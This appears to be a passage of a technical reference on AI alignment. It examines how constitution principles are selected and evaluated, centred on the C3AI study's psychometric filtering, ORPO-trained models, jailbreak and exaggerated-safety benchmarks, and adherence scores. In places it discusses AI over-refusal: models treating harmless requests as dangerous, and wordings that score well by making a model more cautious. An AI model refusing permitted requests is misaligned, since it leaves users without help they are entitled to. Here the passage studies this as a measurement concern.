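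More specific instructions can make the choice of reader model matter much less. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), models from Anthropic's Claude family graded reports against a list of individual checks and gave matching answers on 97% to 98% of the checks, perhaps partly because one company trained all the models. Close agreement doesn't guarantee quality, though. In the same study, one rubric got much worse over several rounds of rewriting, and three Claude models applied the bad version almost identically. Breaking "harmless" into checks would also require someone to decide what counts as harm, which is much of what the developers disagreed about.

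A developer can make stability a better test by choosing models that are less alike. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models, and adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the open-weight judges were right only about two thirds of the time. A developer who rejects a wording because a weak model can't follow it may end up with the simplest text instead of the best one, and may lose a qualification that the model the constitution is written for would have understood.

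Disagreement between models is probably more useful for finding faults in a text than agreement is for choosing between wordings. Zhang and colleagues suggest using disagreement to locate passages that need a clearer definition or another example. In the curriculum case, the two verdicts depend on whether leaving out an established theory counts as inaccurate. The Model Spec's drafters could answer that question in a sentence, but rewriting the rule until all the models agreed might settle it in a way the drafters never intended.

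## C3AI's psychometric selection: choosing by correlations among principles

In C3AI, their study of how to build constitutions, Kyrychenko and colleagues have one model apply many principles to the same conversations. This reverses the test that gives one wording to several models to see whether they read it alike. The researchers then shortlist principles by how the model's choices under each one correlate with its choices under the others. They took the method from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that designs and checks tests and questionnaires. They say it needs no human preference labels, which would make it attractive to a developer who doubts those labels.

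### From 495 items to a table of choices

The initial pool of 495 items included Anthropic's 58 principles from 2023, Kundu and colleagues' nine statements about the good of humanity, and material from Anthropic's public-input project. Other items came from psychological work on basic human values and from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for scoring online comments. The researchers dropped the public constitution, which Anthropic had already reworded, and kept only the 20 public statements that participants agreed with most and the 20 they disagreed with most. Including three general principles, such as "Choose the response that is less harmful", the list came to 185 items.

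They then drew 1,800 conversations from five datasets of human preferences, each with one user message and two responses. Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, picked one of the two responses in each conversation under each principle, for a total of 333,000 choices. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B", so the model had to choose even when applying a principle about financial advice to a question about baking.

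The choices fill a table with a row for each conversation and a column for each principle. With human labels, an entry is 1 if the choice under that principle matches the human choice and 0 if it doesn't. Without them, an entry is 1 if the choice is the first response and 0 if it is the second.

In psychology, each row of such a table usually represents a person. If people who say they worry a lot also tend to say they feel tense, the two questions may reflect a common trait, such as anxiety. In C3AI, each row represents a conversation and one model, Llama-3-8B, gives all the answers, so the correlations describe how that model applies the principles.

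### How the analysis groups and filters principles

Exploratory Graph Analysis (EGA), which Hudson Golino and Sacha Epskamp introduced in 2017, finds groups of related columns. It starts with the correlation between each pair of columns. The correlation is 1 if two principles always lead to the same choice, −1 if they always lead to opposite choices, and 0 if the choices under one principle don't help predict the choices under the other. The 185 principles give 17,020 correlations.

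The next step turns these into a network. Each item is a point, and a line between two points shows how strongly they are associated, as *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* explains. The usual version of EGA measures the association between two items after controlling for all the others, and it sets very weak links to zero. Suppose "more polite" and "less harmful" correlate only because both go along with "more respectful". Once the analysis controls for "more respectful", their link disappears.

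An algorithm then divides the network into clusters. *Identifying key psychological characteristics among Chinese individuals with eating disorders* uses walktrap, an algorithm that takes short random walks along the links. A walk that begins inside a tightly linked group tends to stay there, so walktrap puts points that the walks often connect into the same cluster. Kyrychenko and colleagues found six clusters among the 185 principles and gave them names such as "Ethics, freedoms, and rights".

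A cluster could be an accident of the particular conversations, so Kyrychenko and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample simulates a fresh dataset, for instance by drawing 1,800 rows at random from the original and allowing repeats. A principle's stability is the share of samples in which it falls in its usual cluster. They required a stability above 0.9, which is stricter than the 0.70 accepted in the study of eating disorders.

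A principle also needed a "loading" above 0.25, meaning reasonably strong links to the rest of its cluster. Finally, it had to pass Unique Variable Analysis (UVA), which removes items that duplicate others. Of the 185 principles, 14 passed all these filters. The researchers repeated the process with Anthropic's 58 principles and 300 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and 15 principles passed.

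### Which of several duplicates survives

UVA is the step that selects among equivalent wordings. Psychologists need a step like this because the other filters favor similar items. *Development and Validation of a New Measure of Work Annoyance* points out that researchers who want a highly consistent questionnaire can easily end up with one question repeated in slightly different words.

The measure of duplication is called weighted topological overlap. Let *a* be the strength of the link between two principles, and let *k*₁ and *k*₂ be the total strength of each one's links. For every other principle, multiply its link to one of the two by its link to the other, and let *s* be the sum of these products. The overlap is then

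(*s* + *a*) ÷ (min(*k*₁, *k*₂) + 1 − |*a*|)

The overlap is high when two principles are strongly linked to each other and have similar links to everything else. *Unique Variable Analysis*, the documentation for the standard software, EGAnet, recommends treating a pair as redundant if the overlap is 0.25 or more, citing simulations published in 2023 by Alexander Christensen, Luis Eduardo Garrido and Hudson Golino.

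The software can average redundant columns, which amounts to pooling the wordings. If the developer wants to keep only one, it applies one of two rules:

- With two redundant items, it finds each one's highest overlap with any item outside the pair, and keeps the item for which that figure is lower.
- With three or more, it keeps the item with the highest average overlap with the others in the group.

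So the program keeps the wording in a pair that is more distinct from the rest of the pool, but the most typical wording in a larger group. Adding a paraphrase can therefore change which existing wording survives, even though the paraphrase adds no information about the principle's subject. Suppose "less harmful" and "would do less harm" are redundant, with an overlap of 0.40, and their highest overlaps with any principle outside the pair are 0.20 and 0.15 respectively. The program keeps "would do less harm". Then someone adds "more harmless", which has an overlap of 0.50 with "less harmful" and 0.30 with "would do less harm". The average overlaps within the group are 0.45 for "less harmful", 0.40 for "more harmless" and 0.35 for "would do less harm", so the program now keeps "less harmful".

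Neither rule depends on what the wordings mean. The source code for EGAnet's *Unique Variable Analysis* also ignores whether an overlap is positive or negative. If a reader model obeyed both "Choose the response that is less harmful" and "Choose the response that is more harmful", their columns would be almost mirror images. The program would treat the two as duplicates and might keep either one.

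Many psychologists make this decision themselves instead of leaving it to the software. For *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, UVA identified the redundant questions, and the researchers kept those they judged, on theoretical grounds, to best cover what they wanted to measure. *The Longitudinal Interplay Between Loneliness and Depressive Symptoms During Late Childhood* treated two items as redundant only if their overlap passed the cut-off on two occasions and made sense given what the items meant. Kyrychenko and colleagues don't say whether they used the automatic rule or their own judgment. The choice can't have mattered in some cases, because the pool contained exact duplicates, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", which came from both Anthropic and the public.

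### Four paraphrases that all survived

UVA is meant to reduce repetition, but it did not remove every near-duplicate. The 15 principles selected from Anthropic's list include all four about causing offense outside the West. If every principle is equally likely to be drawn, these four account for about 7% of draws from the full list and 27% from the selected one.

Llama-3-8B may have applied the four differently. But a simplified calculation, made for this reference, shows that the overlap measure also has a weakness with groups of paraphrases. Suppose *n* wordings all correlate with one another at *r* and have no links to anything else. The link between any two of them, after allowing for the others, is *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 2)*r*), and their overlap equals the same number. Two balanced columns that agree on 80% of conversations correlate at 0.60, and two that agree on 94% correlate at 0.88.

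| Number of paraphrases | Overlap if any two agree on 80% | Overlap if any two agree on 94% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

With five or more paraphrases, the overlap falls below 0.25 and the program removes none of them, because each wording's choices are so predictable from the rest of the group that little association is left between any two. Four paraphrases could plausibly fall below the cut-off too, since real networks also contain links to other principles and the software shrinks weak links. The paraphrases' similarity then helps them pass the remaining filters, because they have strong links to one another and form a stable cluster.

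Running UVA more than once may not solve this. *Generative psychometrics via AI-GENIE* repeats it on machine-written questionnaires until no redundant items remain, but the process stops if the first run finds no redundant pair. A developer who wants to find paraphrases would do better to compare the columns directly and look for principles that nearly always lead to the same choice.

### Clusters that follow their sources

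The six clusters closely match the sources of the principles, although Kyrychenko and colleagues interpret them as underlying themes. All 57 principles based on a survey of human values are in one cluster, though their subjects range from wealth to the care of nature. All nine statements about the good of humanity are in another, the 20 most popular public statements are in a third, and most of Anthropic's principles are in two others.

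Oddly, three principles about threats to humanity are each in a different cluster, though competent readers would probably call them equivalent. One, from the public, favors the response that "least threatens humanity". Another, from Kundu and colleagues, favors the one that "indicates less of an overall threat to humanity". Anthropic's version has "presents" in place of "indicates".

Principles from one source may correlate because they share a style that influences Llama-3-8B, or because of how the responses were ordered. Language models often favor a response because of its position, so the researchers randomized the order, but they don't say how often they drew a new one. If they used one random order for all the principles from one source and another for the next source, a preference for the first position would make principles from the same source correlate more strongly. Bootstrap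 samples would not reveal this, because every sample would contain the same pattern.

Either explanation would make it risky to treat the clusters as themes. A developer could check by having the model apply all the principles again with a new random order for every choice. The developer could also rewrite some principles in the style of another source and see whether they changed clusters.

### What the human labels contribute

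The claim that this selection can work without human preferences is largely correct, and some algebra explains why. (The derivation is this reference's own and uses simple correlations.) Write +1 if a principle picks the first response and −1 if it picks the second, and write the human label in the same way. Multiplying a principle's choice by the label gives +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Adding human labels to the table therefore just means multiplying every entry in a row by the same label. Here are four invented pairs:

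| Pair | Principle 1 | Principle 2 | Product | Human label | Principle 1 × label | Principle 2 × label | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The two product columns are identical, because the label appears twice in each product on the right and its square is always 1. The labels can change a correlation only by changing the average of each column. If *P* is the average product and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the column averages, the correlation is

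*r* = (*P* − *m*₁*m*₂) ÷ √((1 − *m*₁²)(1 − *m*₂²))

Suppose two principles agree with each other on 80% of pairs, so that *P* is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Without labels, if each principle picks the first response half the time, both column averages are zero and the correlation is 0.60. With labels, if each principle matches the human choice 57.8% of the time (the average in C3AI), each column average is 0.156 and the correlation is (0.60 − 0.024) ÷ (1 − 0.024), or about 0.59, which is only 0.01 lower.

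Reversing every label turns both averages into −0.156. Their product is still 0.024, so the correlation doesn't change. The network, the clusters and the overlaps all depend on the correlations, so the method would keep the same principles even if every human label were reversed, apart from random variation in the bootstrap samples. Analysts often use a different kind of correlation for two-valued data. That would change the 0.60 and the 0.59, but reversing both columns would still give the same correlation.

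The labels would matter more if the principles matched them more often. Suppose two principles again agree with each other on 80% of pairs, but each matches the human choice on 90%. Each principle is then wrong on 10% of pairs, and they are never wrong on the same pair, so their correlation is about −0.11 with labels, compared with 0.60 without them. Kyrychenko and colleagues say that "the specific assignment of 1s and 0s does not affect the overall analysis". That is true of swapping all the ones and zeros, and approximately true of adding labels when agreement with the labels is as low as in their data. With a better reader model or easier pairs, the table with labels would measure shared mistakes, and the method might select different principles.

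A developer who wants to avoid using human preference labels must also check how the data file orders the responses. If the response people preferred always comes first, coding by position reintroduces the labels.

Labels have so little influence on the selection that biased annotators can't distort it much, but excellent labels wouldn't improve it much either. The correlations can identify principles that duplicate one another and principles that the model applies too erratically to belong to any cluster, but they give no reason to think that one of two consistent wordings is the right one.

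### The pool, the conversations and the reader model

The target must come from other choices, most obviously the choice of which principles go into the pool. If developers filled the pool with instructions to be cruel, the same filters would select a compact and stable set of cruel instructions. C3AI's case was nowhere near that extreme, but the 14 principles selected from the full pool are a strange basis for a constitution. One favors the response that gives the user "the power to make people do what the user wants". Another supports "taking risks that make life exciting". Both come from survey items written to describe what different people value, not to serve as rules for an assistant.

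The 14 principles also leave out a lot. Seven come from the ten general human values, three from the survey items and four from the statements about humanity. None comes from the public's statements, and "Choose the response that is less harmful" was not selected either. Three of the six clusters are unrepresented, including the one about ethics, freedoms and rights, whose principles had the best odds of matching human choices. A developer could avoid this by requiring at least one principle from each cluster, but would then have to decide whether every cluster should be represented.

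The choice of conversations matters because two principles can look alike when no conversation separates them. "Avoid medical advice" and "avoid legal advice" might produce nearly the same choices on requests for insults, where neither is relevant and the model relies on its general preferences, but they would differ on questions about medicine and law. C3AI's two selections suggest that the setting can matter a lot. When Anthropic's 58 principles were tested on their own, 15 passed, but 13 of those had failed when all 58 were part of a larger pool. Both the pool and the conversations had changed, so the results don't show which change was responsible.

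Finally, every choice came from Llama-3-8B. Kyrychenko and colleagues acknowledge that another model might give different results. Their stability score doesn't address this, because the bootstrap samples vary only the conversations. A principle can score above 0.9 because Llama-3-8B consistently misreads it.

### Internal structure as one kind of evidence

Psychometricians could fairly reply to much of this that they never meant correlations among items to establish validity on their own. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly, describe five sources of evidence for validity: the test's internal structure (how its parts relate to one another), its content, the way people arrive at their answers, relations with other measures, and the consequences of using the test. The test of susceptibility to misinformation,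 for example, has an answer key that doesn't come from EGA, because a headline is true or false whatever cluster it belongs to.

If six principles are supposed to express one idea of harmlessness but a model's choices under them are unrelated, something is wrong with the principles, the model or the idea. Correlated choices are weaker evidence that the principles express one idea, because shared misreadings, shared style or a shared preference for the first response can also produce correlations.

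Strong correlations among language models' questionnaire scores do not establish what the scores measure. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, analyzed the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires on many psychological subjects. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores. The dimension seems partly to reflect how readily a model endorses statements about having feelings and a body, which most of the questionnaires were not designed to measure. Someone who looked only at the correlations might have mistaken it for a general personality trait.

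*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a stable structure in 240 questionnaire items. After averaging each model's repeated answers, the researchers recovered the same five dimensions almost exactly, and 218 of the 240 items stayed in the same group. But the models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behavior. This shows that a questionnaire's structure can be stable even when the answers predict a model's behavior poorly, though the setting differs from C3AI, where the model judges other responses instead of describing itself.

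Structure can also vary from model to model. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), models answered a questionnaire that psychologists had designed around five constructs to measure how students manage their own learning. A standard statistical procedure suggested four dimensions for Gemini, five for Claude and Mistral, six for GPT and seven for LLaMA. According to the study, the direction of each dimension is arbitrary, so rerunning the analysis might reverse all the signs. Psychologists normally settle the direction by reading the items. A developer who uses C3AI's method likewise has to read the principles, since the correlations don't indicate which end of a dimension is harmless.

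Kyrychenko and colleagues also present agreement with human choices as a way to select principles, one that developers can combine with the psychometric method. They trained models on both the full Anthropic list and the 15 selected principles. Those models provide evidence about the consequences of the selection, which could not be learned by analyzing the original table.

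## C3AI's trained models: when agreement and test scores differ

Before training any models, Kyrychenko and colleagues measured how often each of their 185 principles led Llama-3-8B to pick the response that people had picked. They then trained one model on Anthropic's 58 principles and another on the 15 that had passed their statistical filters, and tested both. Positive wordings had higher agreement scores, but the trained models seemed to do better on negative ones. Choosing wordings by agreement might therefore lead to worse test results, though much of this conflict disappears when we consider what each score compares.

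### Agreement before training

Average agreement was 57.8%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. It was slightly lower on conversations about harmlessness (56.4%) than on those about helpfulness (58.6%) or general use (58.5%). The principle with the highest agreement (62.5%) was "Close Caregiving", which favors the response that "helps the user take care of people they are close to". The one with the lowest (51.1%) was a principle against building a relationship with the user.

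Each score covers 1,800 conversations, so its standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is far larger than chance would explain, but the order at the top means little, since two other principles scored 62.4% and 62.2%. Few of the conversations can have been about looking after relatives, so Llama-3-8B may often have picked the kinder or more useful response when given the caregiving principle. That principle's score is therefore little reason to conclude that caregiving is the best basis for a constitution. On the helpfulness data, "Choose the response that provides the better answer" scored highest (68.5%), though it gives a model almost no guidance.

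Two of the researchers also labeled each principle as positive (describing what a response should contain) or negative (describing what it should avoid). They used a mixed-effects logistic regression to estimate how framing changes the odds of a match, accounting for differences in agreement across principles and conversations. The odds of a match were 1.27 times as high for positive principles as for negative ones (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.32). Principles about traits ("Be a reliable assistant") did slightly worse than principles about behavior ("Provide a reliable response"), with an odds ratio of 0.95.

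The odds ratio of 1.27 multiplies odds, not probabilities, so it doesn't mean that positive principles are "27% more likely to match human preferences", as Kyrychenko and colleagues interpret it. If negative principles match the human choice 57% of the time, their odds are 0.57 ÷ 0.43, or 1.33. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 1.68, which is a probability of 1.68 ÷ 2.68, or about 63%. A 27% higher probability would be 72%. The ratio applies within a given conversation, and it makes less difference where nearly every principle leads to the same response. For example, a 95% chance of a match would rise only to 96%. The average gap is therefore probably smaller than six percentage points.

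A bigger problem is that the regression compares principles with different content. The negative ones include warnings against giving financial advice or sounding like a medical authority, which are irrelevant to most conversations, so they would score close to 50% however they were phrased. The positive ones include "Choose the response that is more helpful". Kyrychenko and colleagues illustrate the effect of framing with "most reliable" and "least unreliable", but they did not test such matched pairs. A developer could test them by writing a version of each principle with the opposite framing and running both versions on the same conversations. That would take another 333,000 choices by a small model, which requires much less compute than training.

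### Two trained models

The training used 11,230 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data. For each model, the researchers drew principles at random from its constitution to guide the choice between two existing responses. Each principle would apply to about 194 conversations on average in a constitution of 58 principles, and to about 749 in a constitution of 15. They trained with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one and needs no separate preference model. Both models started from OrpoLlama-3-8B, a version of Llama-3-8B that already had some general preference tuning.

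| Test | Starting model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The three safety tests come from TrustLLM, a collection of benchmarks. The jailbreak test uses prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and the misuse test uses open requests for one. The exaggerated safety test measures whether a model treats harmless requests as dangerous. If training had only made the models refuse more often, they would have done better on jailbreaks and misuse but worse on exaggerated safety. Both models did better on all three, which suggests a real improvement.

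It is less clear that the principles caused the improvement. Kyrychenko and colleagues don't report training a model on the same conversations with the original human labels or with random labels, so the conversations themselves may have caused some of the improvement. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) included a control in *Constitutional adapters*. They trained small add-ons to a model on texts consistent with a constitution, trained others on control texts, and subtracted the control add-ons from the constitutional ones. The subtraction made the safety improvements larger, so training on just any text doesn't explain them.

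The C3AI scores also come from one reported training run per constitution, with no margins of error. If answers to different test prompts were independent, the 15-principle model's 9.9-point lead on jailbreaks would be statistically significant with about 180 prompts, and its 1.2-point deficit on misuse with about 11,000. These estimates account only for chance in the choice of test prompts. Another training run would draw different principles for each conversation and might produce a noticeably different model. If repeated runs with one constitution had a standard deviation of five points on the jailbreak test, two of those runs would differ by at least 9.9 points about 16% of the time. With a standard deviation of two points, they would almost never differ by that much. A few repeated runs would have shown which standard deviation is closer to the truth.

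### What the adherence scores measure

Kyrychenko and colleagues also tested adherence, or how well the models followed individual principles. The two trained models and the starting model each answered 300 prompts. For each of Anthropic's 58 principles, Llama-3-8B then compared each trained model's response with the starting model's and picked the better one according to that principle. A trained model's win rate is the share of prompts on which Llama-3-8B picked its response, so 0.5 means no difference. The average win rate was 0.455 for the 58-principle model and 0.459 for the 15-principle model, so Llama-3-8B slightly preferred the starting model, which had not been trained on the principles.

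The averages hide large differences between principles:

| What the principle favors | 58 principles | 15 principles | Among the 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appearance of medical authority | 0.620 | 0.633 | No |
| Fewest unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.603 | 0.643 | No |
| "most harmless, helpful, and honest" | 0.577 | 0.580 | No |
| "the most helpful, honest, and harmless" | 0.337 | 0.320 | No |
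| Universal equality and fair treatment | 0.287 | 0.250 | Yes |
| Humanity's good over the assistant's interests | 0.247 | 0.243 | Yes |
| Ethical awareness without condescension | 0.233 | 0.210 | Yes |

The two principles about being helpful, honest and harmless come closest in the study to a comparison of equivalent wordings. They list the same three adjectives in a different order, and few readers would think they differ in meaning. Yet for the 58-principle model, the win rate is 0.577 with "harmless" first and 0.337 with "helpful" first. Llama-3-8B compared the same 300 pairs of responses both times, so its verdict must have changed on at least 72 of them. For the 15-principle model, it must have changed on at least 78.

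Perhaps Llama-3-8B gave most weight to the first adjective, and the trained models had become more harmless but less helpful. Llama-3-8B could also have favored one position, if the order of the responses stayed the same throughout a principle's test. Either way, the gap can't come from the trained model's behavior, because its responses were identical. A developer who chose between these wordings by adherence would pick the one beginning with "harmless" by a wide margin, without learning which one trains a better assistant.

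Win rates also seem to depend very little on which principles a model trained on. The principles about medical authority and unsupported assumptions were not among the 15, but the 15-principle model scored higher on both than the model that trained on them. It did worse on equality, even though equality was one of its principles and would have guided almost four times as many of its training conversations as the other model's. The two models' scores differ by less than six points on every principle for which Kyrychenko and colleagues report a figure. Most likely, both models learned a similar style from the same conversations, and Llama-3-8B judged that style favorably under some principles and unfavorably under others.

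Kyrychenko and colleagues used Llama-3-8B at nearly every stage of this research. Its choices were the basis for selecting the 15 principles, both trained models were built from it, and what they call "an independent instance" of it judged adherence. A new instance retains nothing from the earlier work but has the same tendencies. If Llama-3-8B misreads a principle during selection, it will probably misread it the same way when judging whether another model follows it.

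### Why agreement and adherence can differ

Kyrychenko and colleagues report that the trained models did well on negatively framed principles and poorly on positively framed ones, the reverse of the agreement result. But two of the ten highest win rates belong to positive principles, and two of the ten lowest, including the lowest of all, belong to negative ones. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that concrete prohibitions are easier for models than abstract ideals because models follow rules rigidly, whereas people adjust for context.

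The two results are compatible because agreement measures how often labels based on a principle match human choices between existing responses, while adherence measures how often the trained model writes a response that beats the starting model's. The principle about medical authority matched human choices only 51.3% of the time, close to the bottom of the list, but had one of the highest win rates. A principle about respecting the user's rights to work, education and healthcare matched 61.6% of choices in the harmlessness data, among the highest scores there, but had win rates of only 0.343 and 0.307.

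Suppose somebody asks how to get back at a roommate. The starting model suggests a calm conversation, and the trained model declines in one sentence. The refusal wins under a principle about avoiding offense, but the advice wins under one about being friendly. People might well prefer friendly responses too. The friendly principle would then have high agreement and low adherence without any misunderstanding.

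The training method makes such results more likely. The model learned from existing pairs of responses, and Kyrychenko and colleagues acknowledge that omitting the step where a model revises its responses may have affected the results. If neither response in a pair is warm, choosing by a principle about warmth only yields the less cold one. The model then learns to imitate a fairly cold response, though it may have been friendlier than both before training. A prohibition has less of this problem, since a dull response can still be inoffensive.

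### The tests and their weights

Test scores have an advantage over agreement because they measure how the assistant behaves, which is what developers care about. But someone has to decide what to test and how much each result counts, and neither model is better on every test. The 15-principle model does better on jailbreaks and exaggerated safety, while the 58-principle model does better on misuse and mathematics.

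Suppose a developer cares only about jailbreaks and misuse, and treats both scores as the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely. (This is a simplification, since Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that their tests use different metrics.) Let *w* be the weight on jailbreaks. The 15-principle model's lead is then

0.099*w* − 0.012(1 − *w*)

The 58-principle model loses by 0.640 to 0.684 when the two tests have equal weight. But suppose the developer weights each test by how often users make such requests, and 95% of harmful requests are open while 5% are jailbreak attempts. The 58-principle model then wins by 0.694 to 0.688. The ranking changes when the jailbreak test's weight, *w*, falls below about 11%.

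Few developers would put so little weight on jailbreaks, because people who work to trick a model may be the most dangerous users. So the choice of weights probably isn't a serious problem for these two models. It would matter more when comparing equivalent wordings, because their scores would usually be close on every test, and a modest change in the weights could determine which wording ranks first.

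A wording can also score better by making a model more cautious instead of teaching it to recognize harm. Lowet and Kurzeja could adjust the strength of their add-ons while the model was in use, and as resistance to jailbreaks rose, compliance with harmless requests fell. One constitution can therefore produce a range of scores. To compare two wordings fairly, a developer could adjust the strength until both versions comply with the same share of harmless requests, then compare their resistance to jailbreaks.

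Reversing the human preference labels would not change the test scores, because the models were trained on labels based on the principles and the benchmarks have their own scoring rules. But the ranking on each safety test would reverse if its scoring rules were reversed to count unsafe answers as safe. The safety rankings therefore still depend on people's judgment of what "harmless" means, though that judgment may be more carefully considered than a crowdworker's quick choice.

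They also had to choose the wording of the test. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a way to check whether this wording matters. A language model paraphrases the benchmark questions while the answer choices stay in the same order, so any change in a score comes from the phrasing. A developer who chooses principles by test scores could paraphrase the safety prompts in the same way. If the highest-scoring principles changed with the paraphrase, the developer would have little reason to trust the result.

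### Whether training can show the effect of one wording

A constitution with 58 principles is poorly suited to comparing two wordings of one of them, because each principle guides only about 194 of the 11,230 labels in this training set. If two wordings lead to different labels on 6% of conversations, as in the earlier invented example, changing the wording affects about 12 labels. No test is likely to detect the effect of so few labels on a trained model. Using that principle alone for all the training would raise the number of changed labels to about 670, but the wording might work differently alongside the other principles.

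Repeated training runs would also take a lot of compute. Suppose one wording improves a test score by one point on average, and repeated runs with the same wording have a standard deviation of two points. Developers would need about 63 runs for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Comparing labels directly takes far less compute, and developers could save training for wordings that produce clearly different labels.

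As of October 2026, no published study seems to have trained separate models on matched rewordings of a principle and compared them. *Beyond Preferences* compares models trained on two constitutions, but the constitutions came from different methods and differ in content. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* has the same limitation.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a possible shortcut, which is to train a model to reason about whatever constitution it receives. Each training prompt is paired with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool of principles that people had supplied, and the model can then receive a new constitution at the time of use. The study tests this on principles left out of training, with a language model as the judge and human checks on that judge. A developer could give both wordings to the same trained model and compare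 its responses, which removes the differences between training runs. The result might not carry over to a model trained on only one wording, but it would be a way to find wordings worth testing further without training a model on each one.

### How imperfect measures can correct one another

Agreement, adherence and benchmark scores all have faults, but a developer may not need a perfect measure if several imperfect ones can expose each other's errors. Campbell and Fiske (1959) developed this idea for psychological tests in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treat agreement between very similar methods of measuring a trait as reliability, and agreement between very different, independent methods as convergent validity. A test also needs discriminant validity, meaning it doesn't correlate too strongly with tests of something else.

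One of their examples, from research published in 1934, shows why a test needs both. Schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy and honesty, and the ratings correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children had probably formed a general impression of each classmate and applied it to every question, which psychologists call a halo effect. Someone who saw only the 0.74 correlation might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

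The adherence scores have a similar weakness. Models with different constitutions got almost the same score on each principle, so the scores barely distinguish training on a principle from training without it. Yet two wordings of one idea got very different scores. The safety benchmarks are stronger evidence, because TrustLLM's prompts don't come from Anthropic's harmlessness data and the trained models scored better than the starting one on all three tests. The test of exaggerated safety also helps distinguish a safer model from one that merely refuses more.

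Campbell and Fiske point out that whether something counts as a trait or a quirk of the test method depends on what the tester wants to measure. The abstract of *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent proposal to update their framework, still lists this ambiguity among the framework's practical problems. For example, a tendency to refuse is part of what the test should measure if the developer wants a cautious assistant, but a source of error if the developer wants one that prevents harm by giving good advice.

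### Thermometers without a true temperature

Early scientists had to choose among thermometers with no correct readings to check them against. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes the problem in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, which Granados Mateo (2026) summarizes in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Scientists could mark the freezing and boiling points of water on mercury and alcohol thermometers, but the two disagreed in between. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, when mercury read 50 degrees, alcohol read 44 and a thermometer filled with water read 26. Scientists couldn't tell which liquid expanded evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperature.

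In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, as they should if the type is accurate. Mercury thermometers did not. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5, and one made with another kind read 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. This gave Regnault a reason to prefer air without assuming any theory of heat.

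Testing one wording on several reader models is much like Regnault's test, and it has the same limitation. Chang notes that several types of thermometer could each have been consistent and still have disagreed with the others. Similarly, models might agree on how to apply each of two wordings even though the wordings lead to different labels, and the developer would still have to choose a wording.

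Physicists needed agreement between instruments of different kinds. Claude Pouillet found that an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple (which uses the electric current from a heated junction of two metals) all gave a freezing point for mercury of around −40°C. An error in how alcohol expands would not also distort an electric current, so all three were unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

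Cronbach and Meehl's example of people coming to trust thermometers over the sense of touch illustrates what Chang calls epistemic iteration, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one that can correct it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains why this circularity need not be a problem: people refine the concept and the instruments together, and each round makes the results fit together better. Anthropic's revised instruction about evasive answers was one such round. But repetition doesn't guarantee progress. NYU compares epistemic iteration to Newton's method for solving equations, which can fail to reach a solution if the first guess is bad.

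### What would have to be independent

Measures can correct one another only if their errors come from different sources. Suppose three measures each score the better of two wordings higher 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will score the better wording higher 34.3% of the time and the worse one higher 2.7% of the time. So when all three agree, and neither wording looked better beforehand, they are right about 93% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they are right only 70% of the time, the same as a single measure.

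Much of the evidence in C3AI is closer to the second case because it depends on Llama-3-8B. Anthropic's harmlessness data supplied some of the conversations used to measure agreement, all of those used to select the 15 principles and train the models, and the prompts used to test adherence. The benchmarks are more independent, but they may also score refusals higher, for the same reason that Anthropic's early annotators preferred them.

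A developer comparing two wordings about harm could use three measures with less in common. Crowdworkers could choose between the trained models' responses to new prompts. Specialists who haven't seen the constitution could check the content. For example, a chemist could judge whether advice about cleaning products would prevent an injury. The developer could also count how often each model refuses requests that a separate group has already judged harmless. Tone may sway crowdworkers but doesn't affect the refusal count, and crowdworkers would probably notice a condescending remark that the chemist might overlook. The developer shouldn't use any of these results to choose a wording before the final comparison, or the wording may fit the quirks of all three measures.

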